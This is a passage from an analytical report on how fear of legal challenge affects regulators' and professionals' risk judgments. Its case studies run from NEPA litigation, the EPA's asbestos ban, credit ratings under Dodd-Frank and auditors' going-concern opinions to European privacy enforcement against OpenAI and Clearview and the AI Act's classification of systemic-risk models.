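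People who want to change NEPA tend to think that lawsuits under it are very common, while its defenders tend to think they are rare. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, counted 1,499 suits between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. They estimated that agencies made about 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, so opponents sued over roughly one in 450.

No one counts all NEPA decisions, so Ruple and Race estimated the total from the number of impact statements agencies published each year. They assumed, from a government estimate, that these made up 1 per cent of all reviews. Adelman and Glicksman, in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, estimated about 145,000 reviews a year for a slightly later period, which would mean one lawsuit for about every 1,260 reviews. In both estimates, about 95 per cent of the reviews are categorical exclusions,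 which few people have reason to contest.

Bennon and Wilson looked only at large energy and transport projects that had completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Of 355 such projects, 100 ended up in court before construction, and 89 of those faced a claim under NEPA. The rate was 64 per cent for solar farms, 38 per cent for wind farms, 31 per cent for power lines and 26 per cent for new highways. The article gives both 50 and 56 per cent for pipelines. Some of these groups are small (22 solar projects and 13 wind projects), so the differences between them are rough.

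| What the researchers counted | Share challenged |
| --- | --- |
| All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 (Ruple and Race) | 0.22% |
| Final impact statements whose adequacy a court ruled on, 2001–2013 (Ruple and Race) | 16.1% |
| Impact statements, 2001–2015 (Adelman and Glicksman) | 20% |
| Large energy and transport projects with impact statements, 2010–2018 (Bennon and Wilson) | 28% |

These figures are compatible. Agencies finish about 240 impact statements a year, counting supplements to earlier ones. If opponents challenge 20 per cent of them, that is 48 suits. The other 67 or so suits are spread over some 51,000 smaller decisions, or about one in 760. A clerk who approves routine repairs has little reason to expect a suit, but an official in charge of a solar farm's impact statement should expect one. The second official's odds are more relevant to the anticipatory effect. Those odds may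 understate the threat, because some agencies will have avoided a suit by writing the longer document or giving opponents what they wanted.

Ruple and Race also found that agencies that took longer over their environmental impact statements faced fewer suits relative to the number they issued, but they compared only eight agencies and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years, and its share of the litigation was 0.3 times its share of the statements. The Forest Service took 2.9 years, and its ratio was 1.4. The Fish and Wildlife Service, however, took longer than most and had the highest ratio, 1.8. Ruple and Race warn that rushing a statement may lose more time in court than it saves.

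Bennon and Wilson noticed that industries with longer reviews faced fewer suits, as did agencies with longer reviews. Solar farms spent an average of 2.4 years in review and new highways 9.6 years. In their explanation, private investors lose a lot of money by waiting, so they would rather finish the review and risk a lawsuit, while a public highway department can afford to keep revising. However, projects for which the agency had written a supplementary statement were more likely to end up in court, probably because agencies write these when they already expect a suit. None of these comparisons between agencies, industries or projects shows how many suits a longer statement prevents.

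### Judges and presidents

Environmental groups bring about 70 per cent of NEPA cases in the district courts, where most cases begin. They win 35 per cent of these cases, while other plaintiffs win 16 per cent. Adelman and Glicksman take this as a sign that the groups sue on the merits, since groups suing only for delay would lose more often. This is reasonable, but a group can pick strong cases and still value the delay. The median case lasts 23 months, which may be long enough for an investor to give up or a new governor to take office.

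The outcome also depends on the judge and the president. Adelman and Glicksman studied 15 years of cases under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In the district courts, plaintiffs were 2.8 times as likely to win under Bush as under Obama, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. They were also 2.5 times as likely to win in the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states and is where plaintiffs file about half of all NEPA cases. On appeal under Bush, they won 38 per cent of cases before panels with a Democratic-appointed majority and 17 per cent before other panels. Under Obama, that gap almost disappeared.

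Adelman and Glicksman suggest that judges respond both to the statute and to the administration. Under a Republican president, a Democratic appointee tends to sympathise with NEPA's aims and distrust the agency, which both help the plaintiff. Under a Democratic president, the same judge's sympathy with NEPA still helps the plaintiff, but trust in the agency helps the government. Part of the difference between presidents may simply be that agencies under Bush did worse reviews, but that would not explain why Republican and Democratic appointees disagreed so much about the same administration's work.

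An impact statement takes a median of 3.6 years, so an official who starts one under a friendly president may have to defend it under another, and can't know which judge will hear the case. Masur's patent officials also couldn't know which judges would hear an appeal. In both settings the safe course is to prepare for the least sympathetic judges, which meant granting more patents at the patent office and mostly means writing more under NEPA.

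### Does the stated risk change?

An agency has little reason to understate environmental harm in a full impact statement. NEPA lets it proceed however severe the harm is, and it is more likely to lose in court if it omits the harm. It also has no obvious reason to exaggerate. We should therefore expect the fear of NEPA suits to lengthen the analysis more than it changes the conclusions.

A survey of Forest Service officials, cited by Bennon and Wilson, asked what determined whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement. The officials often ranked the project's likely environmental impacts below the likelihood of litigation, the degree of public controversy and political attention. The legal test is whether the effects will be significant, so the survey is evidence that the threat of challenge can alter a risk classification. A project with angrier opponents may be put in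 a higher category than another with the same expected harm.

The survey covers a single agency, which was the defendant in 35 per cent of all NEPA suits between 2001 and 2013. Its officials may also have seen controversy as a sign of harms they had missed. And agencies have a strong reason to prefer an assessment to a full statement, which is much slower and more expensive. The assessment will look attractive where nobody is likely to sue. Bennon and Wilson describe agencies that plan projects, or divide them up, so that each stays below the threshold of significance.

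Testing whether agencies misstate the harm itself would require comparing their predictions with what happened after construction. AASHTO's *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from the association of state highway and transportation departments, says information on this is limited or non-existent. It estimates that a study would cost less than $250,000, a small fraction of what the Department of Energy was spending on a single environmental impact statement.

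Better evidence comes from Britain, where *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* followed up 865 predictions about 28 projects. The researchers could check only 488 of them, and judged 383 of these (79 per cent) to be accurate or nearly accurate. The accuracy rate for all 865 would be 44 per cent if every prediction they could not check was wrong, and 88 per cent if every one was right. The large number of uncheckable predictions is itself a problem, because a prediction too vague to check is also hard to challenge.

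To detect a skew, we would need to know how many of the 105 inaccurate predictions overstated the harm, how many understated it, and whether the balance differed for projects whose opponents were likely to sue. An accuracy rate doesn't show this. Even a clear tendency to overstate harm could have a cause other than the threat of lawsuits. Until 1986, for example, federal rules required agencies to include a worst-case analysis when important information was missing.

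### The Utah railway

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how much an agency may leave out of an environmental review. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court set the approval aside, partly because it found that the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the line would encourage in the basin and the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

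The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025 without a dissent. In the majority opinion, Justice Kavanaugh told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about which effects to study and in how much depth. The Board did not have to study the effects of separate projects such as oil wells and refineries. A gap in a statement would no longer be enough, by itself, to block a project. Kavanaugh also blamed earlier rulings for encouraging agencies to write ever longer statements for fear of litigation. Three other justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground, that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what its customers might do with the oil.

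If agencies believe that judges will follow the ruling, they have less reason to study the extra topic. Suppose that studying it now lowers the chance of a two-year delay by half a percentage point instead of a full one. The study still takes a week but saves only about half a week on average. Agencies would then probably drop the topics they had included only for the judge. They may also drop some that mattered, because judges would also defer to an agency that left out a topic carelessly.

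The ruling's effect on agencies' behaviour will be difficult to measure because much else changed at about the same time. Congress had already set page limits and a two-year deadline in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a rewriting of the NEPA rules, and the central regulations lapsed in April, a month before the ruling. The Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, among others, published new procedures in early July, according to the Congressional Research Service. These procedures show that agencies wanted a lighter process, but the president had told them to adopt one before the ruling. Researchers might learn more by comparing federal reviews with reviews under states' own environmental laws, since the ruling does not bind state courts on those laws.

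### The asbestos ban

Under NEPA, opponents of a project usually complain that the agency studied too little before approving it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed companies to make the same complaint about EPA decisions to restrict a chemical. The best-known case concerned asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products. It estimated that this would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it discounted future lives, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, leaving it in force only for new uses and for a few products that had already left the market.

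The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but they held that the EPA had gone almost straight to a ban without properly assessing milder measures, such as warning labels or controls on particular uses. The law required the agency to use the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. The judges also objected to the cost. The EPA's totals imply roughly $2 million to $5 million for each death avoided, but the figure varied enormously between products. For asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, the court calculated that the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

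The EPA now had to analyze every milder alternative separately before it could ban a chemical, but it could leave a chemical alone without any analysis. It did not revise and reissue the asbestos rule, and it did not use the same power to restrict any other existing chemical until 2019, when it banned the sale of certain paint strippers to consumers. Observers usually conclude that the defeat deterred the agency.

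That is probably part of the explanation. However, the EPA had restricted only a handful of substances under this power in the 15 years before the ruling, so the drop to none afterwards was small. Congress had also ordered it to deal with one group of those substances, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. American asbestos consumption had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1973, largely because manufacturers faced compensation claims from sick workers, so a second attempt at a ban would have prevented fewer deaths than the first.

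Fear of another lawsuit is also hard to separate from the burden of the law as the court had read it. Even an agency that did not fear being sued would have had to compare all those alternatives, and it might reasonably have decided to use its staff for something else. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still entering the country. The ban suggests that the legal standard had been a large part of the obstacle. But Congress had also ordered the EPA to evaluate chemicals by fixed deadlines, and that duty may explain the return to regulation as much as the easier test does.

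Companies challenged the new ban as well. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later.

The EPA never withdrew its finding that asbestos causes cancer. The 1991 defeat may have made the agency willing to tolerate more harm before acting, but there is no sign that it lowered the agency's estimate of the harm.

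### Policy choices presented as science

In the asbestos case, the court faulted the EPA's choices about costs and alternatives, not its toxicology. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that agencies protect themselves from this kind of criticism by presenting policy choices as scientific findings.

Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 20 per cent of rats at 10,000 times the dose that people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the chemical will cause cancer in 20 people in a million. If the risk falls with the square of the dose, it will cause cancer in two people in a billion. If there is a safe dose somewhere between the human dose and the rats' dose, it may harm nobody. The experiment can't settle which assumption is right, and an experiment at the human dose would need millions of rats. The agency has to pick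 an assumption, and a sensible choice depends partly on whether it would rather risk clearing a harmful chemical or restricting a safe one.

An official could openly explain having chosen the more cautious assumption. But the Supreme Court said in 1983, in a case about nuclear waste, that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A rule is therefore safer in court if the official writes that the science indicates a risk of 20 in a million than if the official admits making a choice. Wagner thought agencies had other reasons to present policy choices as science, such as avoiding blame from politicians for an unpopular choice.

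In her theory, the distortion of the report can go in either direction, because an agency can hide a lenient assumption inside a risk estimate as easily as a cautious one. Either way, the agency overstates how much is known, and a reader can no longer tell which parts of the estimate come from the evidence and which from the agency's own decision threshold.

Wagner supported the argument with examples from standards and court rulings, so it is hard to say how common the practice is. The EPA has sometimes been open about its assumptions. Its general guidelines on cancer risk, first published in 1986, acknowledge that the proportional rule is a default for when better evidence is missing. The agency was also open in 1998, when it set a goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water. It conceded that the best available evidence pointed to a safe dose, but kept the cautious default while it consulted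 further. The chlorine industry sued, and in 2000 an appeals court threw out the goal. The EPA might have lost however it had worded the decision, because the drinking water law required it to use the best available science, but its admission made the industry's case much easier to prove.

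## Credit ratings and financial audits

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, while auditors check companies' accounts and have to warn investors if a company may soon fail. Both judge risk, and the company they judge usually pays them, as developers often pay the auditors of AI systems. A company that dislikes its credit rating or audit report can often switch to another agency or auditor, whereas a chemical company that dislikes the EPA's judgment can sue but can't choose another regulator.

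### Who pays and who sues

Investors used to pay credit rating agencies for ratings. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), the agencies began charging borrowers instead in the 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to copy reports. Borrowers would rather have a high rating than an accurate one, and they can challenge an agency that gives low ratings without a lawyer or a public argument, because they may take their business to a competitor.

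Credit rating agencies do seem to respond to competition for business. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn of Fitch's growth in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated. As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies inflated their ratings, and rating quality fell. Baghai and Becker found in 2020 that agencies with damaged reputations could win back market share by issuing optimistic ratings.

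Auditors face similar pressure. According to accounting professor Steven Kaplan, a warning may lead investors to sell their shares and creditors to turn on the company, and clients tell their auditors this (*Breaking bad news may deter suits*, W. P. Carey Magazine, 2013).

Investors push the other way, because they may sue if a highly rated borrower defaults or a company collapses without a warning from its auditor, but have little reason to sue over a low rating for a company that survives. In the threshold formula, R is mostly lost business and C is mostly lawsuits. Changing liability law alters C, while changing who pays the auditor alters R. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made the second kind of change for pollution auditors.

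### Harsher or better informed?

Suppose 1,000 companies are in financial trouble and 100 of them will fail within a year. An auditor or rating agency issues 150 warnings, 60 of them about companies that do fail. If its legal liability then rises, it may respond by warning more readily on the same evidence or by doing better research.

| | Warnings | Failures caught | False alarms | Chance that a warned company fails |
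| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Warns more readily | 250 | 75 | 175 | 30% |
| Does better research | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |

Warning more readily and doing better research would each cut the firm's missed failures from 40 to 25, so a researcher who looks only at failed companies can't tell which the firm did. The price of a company's bonds after a warning should help distinguish them. It should fall less if the firm is warning more readily, because each warning is then weaker evidence that the company will fail, and more if the firm's research has improved.

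Warning more readily can reduce total harm, depending on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the total falls from 450 to 400 when a missed failure is nine times as harmful, but rises from 130 to 200 when the two are equally harmful.

### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies had given high ratings to complex securities, many backed by mortgages, that defaulted in huge numbers in 2007 and 2008. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Before then, agencies had defeated most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, so investors had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Under the Act, investors had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. It also made it easier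 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to penalise agencies.

The Act made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new security, so the agencies immediately refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze until the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings for those securities.

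Investors made little use of their new right to sue. A law review article by Guo found very few class actions against rating agencies in the five years after the Act. If liability changed ratings in that period, it did so mostly because agencies anticipated lawsuits.

Dimitrov and colleagues examined 26,625 rating announcements for bonds of non-financial American companies from January 2006 to May 2012. After adjusting for the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a "junk" rating (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the Act. For a bond with an even chance of a junk rating, that would mean an increase to about 54 per cent. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. This raised the average bond's chance of a false warning by about 14 percentage points.

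Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02 per cent around a downgrade before the Act, but by only 0.65 per cent after it. Share prices also reacted less, though that difference was only weakly significant. The response of bond prices to upgrades did not change. The agencies thus appeared to be issuing harsher ratings without telling investors more.

Without the adjustments, average ratings improved after the Act and false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent of announcements, because companies were recovering from the recession. So the result depends on how well the adjustments account for that recovery.

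The false-warning measure is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and an agency correctly rates them all as junk. About 95 of those ratings will count as false warnings. Because defaults are so rare, the measure comes close to counting junk ratings a second time. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, so there were no missed defaults in that period for harsher ratings to prevent. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years for a default, but the longer period only partly solves the problem.

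Their comparison between industries is more persuasive. Moody's and S&P had inflated their ratings most where Fitch was a strong competitor. If the Act had made them more disciplined, ratings should have fallen furthest in those industries. Defensive ratings should have been most common where Fitch was weak, because the two agencies had more future profit to lose there from a damaged reputation.

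The changes were concentrated in industries where Fitch had a small market share. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a junk rating were 2.27 times as high after the Act, and the average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.49 to 0.40 per cent. In the other industries, neither rating levels nor the price response to downgrades changed significantly. Ratings also became harsher after the 2001 recession, but that change did not differ between industries in this way, so an ordinary recovery is unlikely to explain the difference after the Act.

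### What later studies found

The period before the Act included the financial crisis, when downgrades moved prices unusually far. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) dates the crisis from December 2007 to July 2010, more than half of the "before" period that Dimitrov and colleagues used. When Jankowitsch and colleagues separated the crisis from the rest of that period, the result for non-financial companies reversed. These companies' bonds lost an average of 0.70 per cent around a downgrade before the crisis and 1.10 per cent after the Act.

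The crisis does not explain the whole disagreement, because the two teams also measured different reactions after the Act (0.65 and 1.10 per cent). Jankowitsch and colleagues followed bonds for two more years, excluded those that rarely traded, and averaged prices over several days.

Jankowitsch and colleagues did find signs of a skew. After the Act, the market anticipated upgrades more than before, which suggests that the agencies had become slower to raise ratings. The researchers think this may be because investors are much more likely to sue over a rating that is too high. For banks and other financial companies, whose risks are harder to assess, the fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 0.45 to 0.24 per cent. Extra research on these companies may not have been worth the cost to the agencies, even with the added liability.

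Two studies that compared ratings with actual defaults, instead of market prices, are more favourable to the agencies. According to Jankowitsch and colleagues, deHaan (2017) found that non-financial ratings became more accurate after the crisis. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that ratings predicted defaults better, partly because they came to depend more on verifiable financial figures. Such figures are also easy to defend in court. As in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the agencies may have put more effort into what an overseer could check, and in this case their predictions improved.

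The Act also ended the agencies' exemption from a rule that bars companies from disclosing information selectively. According to *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017), downgrades became more likely to follow a company's public earnings announcement. A downgrade that reflects news that is already public will hardly move prices, even if the agency doesn't fear being sued. The agencies, however, said the change would have little effect on their access to private information.

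The Act may have influenced the agencies more than their wish to please clients did. Francesca Toscano compared ratings from S&P, which borrowers pay, with ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were lower after the Act, according to the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*. We would expect them to be higher if the wish to keep clients had still been the stronger influence. The comparison does not show which agency's ratings were right.

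The European Union tightened its own rules on rating agencies in stages from 2009, and in 2013 it made the agencies liable to civil claims. Jones and colleagues studied ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 European countries from 2006 to mid-2016. After the rules tightened, ratings fell, false warnings increased and downgrades moved markets less. There was some evidence that upgrades moved markets more. Jones and colleagues attribute these changes more to the agencies' fear of regulators than to concern for their reputations. Of the fines the paper lists, only one, for €30,000, came before the end of the data, so the agencies were again responding mostly to penalties they might face.

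The evidence is therefore strongest for financial companies. Investors learned less from downgrades of these companies after the reforms in both America and Europe, whereas the American results for other companies conflict. Liability may improve risk judgments where better evidence is easy to collect and check, but only make them harsher where it isn't. This would be worth testing in other fields.

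### The going-concern opinion

Auditing provides a test in the opposite direction, because Congress reduced auditors' liability. American auditors must issue a going-concern opinion when they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for a reasonable period. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors, and usually limited an auditor's damages to its own share of the blame. Suppose investors lose $100 million in a company that goes bankrupt, and a court finds the auditor 10 per cent responsible. Before the Act, the auditor could have owed the full $100 million if nobody else could pay, whereas afterwards it would normally owe $10 million.

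The same Act wrote into federal law the auditors' existing professional duty to assess whether a company could survive. If that duty had been the main influence on auditors, warnings should have become more common.

Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. In *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, Geiger (2001) reports that auditors were less likely to warn of a company's failure after the Act, allowing for the company's size and financial condition. Auditors gave fewer warnings to companies with milder problems, which Geiger attributes to the greater discretion auditors have in such cases.

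All of these companies failed, so whenever auditors gave no warning, they missed a real failure. But the auditors may also have given fewer false alarms to companies that survived, which a sample of bankrupt companies can't show. The sample shows that auditors were more lenient when they faced less liability, but it doesn't show that their judgments were less informative.

*Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) looked at 1,871 companies in financial difficulty, whether or not they later failed. Auditors were less likely to warn in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. The second drop does not fit the theory well, since the reform was already in force by 1996. Auditors may have needed a few years to learn how much safer from lawsuits they were, or the boom of the late 1990s may have made them more optimistic about weak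 companies.

The 1995 reform applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected group of auditors for comparison. The raw number of warnings is a poor measure of the reform's effect because it also changes with the economy. It peaked at 2,853 in 2008 and had fallen to 1,515 by 2023, according to The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004*.

Changes in state law allow a better comparison. In 1992, California sharply restricted outsiders' ability to sue auditors for negligence, and New Jersey did the same in 1995. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) compares auditors' warnings about companies in those states and elsewhere, before and after the changes. Auditors became significantly less likely to warn about companies in the two states, relative to companies elsewhere. A national boom can't easily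 explain that difference, so this is the strongest evidence that liability itself affects how readily auditors warn.

### Does a warning protect the auditor?

Researchers cannot easily tell from lawsuit records whether warnings prevent suits, because auditors warn most often when they already expect a suit. Suppose a warning cuts the chance that a risky company's auditor is sued from 10 to 5 per cent, while a safer company's auditor has a 4 per cent chance of being sued without a warning. If auditors warn only about the risky companies, the rate of suits will be higher with warnings (5 per cent) than without them (4 per cent), even though each warning halved the risk.

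Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, dealt with this by estimating the two effects together. They found that auditors were more likely to warn when the risk of a lawsuit was higher, and less likely to be sued once they had warned. If investors sued anyway, auditors who had warned were less likely to pay a large settlement, which W. P. Carey Magazine defines as more than $2 million. The evidence on dismissals and small settlements was less clear. The sample was fairly small, with 147 financially stressed companies and outcomes for 127 lawsuits.

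Kaplan regards this as good news, because the law rewards auditors for telling investors the truth despite pressure from clients. That is reasonable when an auditor has serious doubts and is tempted to stay quiet. But a warning also protects an auditor whose doubts are slight. If the company fails, the auditor can point to the warning, and if it survives, investors have little reason to sue. The auditor still risks losing the client, but that may not deter an auditor from issuing a warning if they fear a lawsuit large enough to threaten the firm.

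To test whether greater liability makes auditors' warnings harsher but no more informative, researchers would need to follow companies that survived as well as those that failed, and check whether the share of warned companies that fail goes down or up.

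## European regulators and general-purpose AI

European regulators have made only a few formal decisions about general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT), so the evidence about these regulators comes from individual cases. Rating agencies and auditors make thousands of judgments a year, which lets researchers compare judgments made before and after a change in the law.

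### The fine on OpenAI

On 2 November 2024 the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) fined OpenAI €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard the case, the Garante had found five infringements. OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for using personal data before training its models. Its privacy policy gave people too little information, it had no system for checking users' ages, and it had not reported a data breach of 20 March 2023 to the Garante. It had also failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered a second, six-month campaign in all the main Italian media.

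Only some of these findings are risk judgments. The need for age checks is one, because it depends on how likely a chatbot is to harm children. Whether OpenAI reported the breach is a question of fact.

OpenAI contested the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court published its reasons on 28 May, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). They deal only with the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

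Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority, called the lead authority. A company with no EU base can face the authorities of every member state at once. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. Italy's Garante had notified OpenAI of its charges less than three weeks earlier, and imposed the fine nine months later.

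The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before Ireland took charge, and it sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The court added that a judge who had to separate finished infringements from continuing ones would need to examine the substance of a case before knowing which authority was entitled to bring it.

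The court did not examine the other nine grounds, so it did not decide whether the Garante's findings were correct. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. The court explained how Italy lost its power but not how Ireland could have gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland has no such power, nobody can punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT.

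Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has no base in the EU and is under investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek obtained recognition for a European base a month before the first fine, that fine and every other pending case would fall, so a company could defeat an authority's findings without disputing any of them.

PPC Land reported that in June 2026 the Garante could still have appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, listed no appeal as of 21 November, though the Garante may have filed one.

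### Fear of lawsuits or a transfer to Ireland?

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. None has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). One possible reason is that they saw OpenAI sue the Garante and did not want to be sued too. Another is that they thought Ireland was now responsible for the case.

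The court in Rome noted that other authorities had handed their files to Ireland, which supports the second explanation. A Europe-wide task force also acknowledged in May 2024 that authorities should transfer cases about continuing infringements. If an authority gives up a case because it thinks the law requires this, that is not an anticipatory effect as defined here, although the two can be hard to tell apart when the law is unclear.

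Cross-Border Data Forum recounts an anecdote that doesn't fit so well. Shortly after the Italian fine became public in December 2024, a representative of another authority said that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear soon, but it never did. Ireland had been the lead authority for ten months by then, so this authority evidently still believed it could act, and later changed its mind. OpenAI's lawsuit may have frightened it, or its lawyers may have reread the 2019 opinion.

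Companies with no base in the EU allow a better comparison, because no authority can pass their cases to Ireland. The Garante blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. In April 2025, a few weeks after the court suspended the fine on OpenAI, the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It kept penalising AI companies where its power to penalise them was clearer, which suggests jurisdiction mattered more than fear of another lawsuit. But Luka is a small company, and neither it nor DeepSeek was likely to fight as hard as OpenAI in an Italian court.

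If the cases went to Ireland, it also matters whether the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission, is afraid of the companies it regulates. Its recent actions suggest that it does not avoid all conflict with large companies. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, the authority's fines came to just over €530 million in 2025, almost all from one decision against TikTok. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

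Its critics reply that large fines have little effect if companies can delay them in court. The privacy group noyb calculated that the Irish authority had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had announced against major companies, as PPC Land reports, with billions of euros under appeal. The Irish authority has also been more lenient than its counterparts wanted. After authorities in other countries objected to its draft decision against WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board made it increase the fine, to €225 million in 2021. That procedure is unusual because it lets someone other than the company contest a judgment for being too lenient. In the threshold formula, it raises C, the cost to the official of clearing a company.

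On balance, the transfer to Ireland explains the missing decisions on ChatGPT better than fear of being challenged does, though that fear may become more important from now on. A few days before the ruling in Rome, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon. The court largely accepted the findings against the company but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled or companies are still contesting about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. Many of the contested fines may turn out to be sound, but any authority preparing a large one now has reason to spend more time on its procedure. Some of that work would be useful in a case like Amazon's, because fault and proportionality affect how much a company deserves to pay.

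### Clearview and the British regulator

The British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also lost a case on jurisdiction and appealed. In May 2022 it had fined Clearview AI just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview is an American company that has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them.

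A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023. Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security agencies or their contractors, and the tribunal held that British data protection law did not cover work for foreign governments. As in Rome, the regulator lost without any finding that it had exaggerated the harm. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law does cover a private company that serves foreign governments, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

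By then, three and a half years had passed since the fine, and no tribunal had decided whether Clearview deserved it. But the appeal had removed a defence that other foreign companies could have used, so the regulator should face slightly less legal risk when it acts against them. The EPA, by contrast, gave up on its asbestos rule after losing in court. A regulator may be more willing to appeal when it has lost on a question of law that a higher court can settle than when it would have to redo its analysis, as the EPA would have.

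### Who can contest what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the problem that undid the Italian fine. The European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, so a developer can't change its regulator by opening a subsidiary in another member state.

The most important classification under these rules is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

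A developer whose model passes that threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation if it has new reasons, and if that fails, it can ask again after another six months. It can also sue in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months of a decision.

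| Route | Who can use it | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments submitted with the notification | The developer | A model above 10^25 stays out of the category |
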